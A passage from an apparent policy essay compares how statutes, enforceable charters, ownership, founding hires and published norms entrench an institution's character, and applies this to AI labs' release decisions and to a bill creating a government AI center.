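| Statute | Many people can block its repeal | A new majority or a crisis | Decades, occasionally a century |
| Charter that outsiders can enforce | Courts, state officials or trustees | A renegotiation, a sale or the company's failure | Decades, if the company survives |
| Ownership and voting rights | The holders want to keep control | A sale, new funding, or the holders' death or departure | As long as the holders stay, or longer if they choose successors |
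| First hires | They recruit and train people like themselves | Rapid growth and departures | Ten or twenty years, or longer with a steady source of similar recruits |
| Published norms | Reputation and staff loyalty | Competition or a decision by managers | A few years |

The order could change in particular cases. Foresters dominated the Forest Service for longer than many agencies with their own statutes have existed, but no AI organization yet has an equivalent of the forestry schools that supplied its recruits. A statute can also protect an agency's existence without protecting its daily work. Ownership is powerful while it lasts, but owners who keep control may still change their promises, as Anthropic's founders did when they weakened the commitment to pause.

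The most durable way to shape an institution is also the hardest to correct, so it suits the features founders are surest about. A lab's charter could fix who may block a dangerous release and how to replace those people. The tests a model must pass could go in a published policy, which managers can revise every year. The bill to establish the American AI center in law does nearly the opposite by limiting how many technical experts the center may hire. Congress could instead guarantee the center's independence and its right to publish, and let its director decide how many experts it needs.
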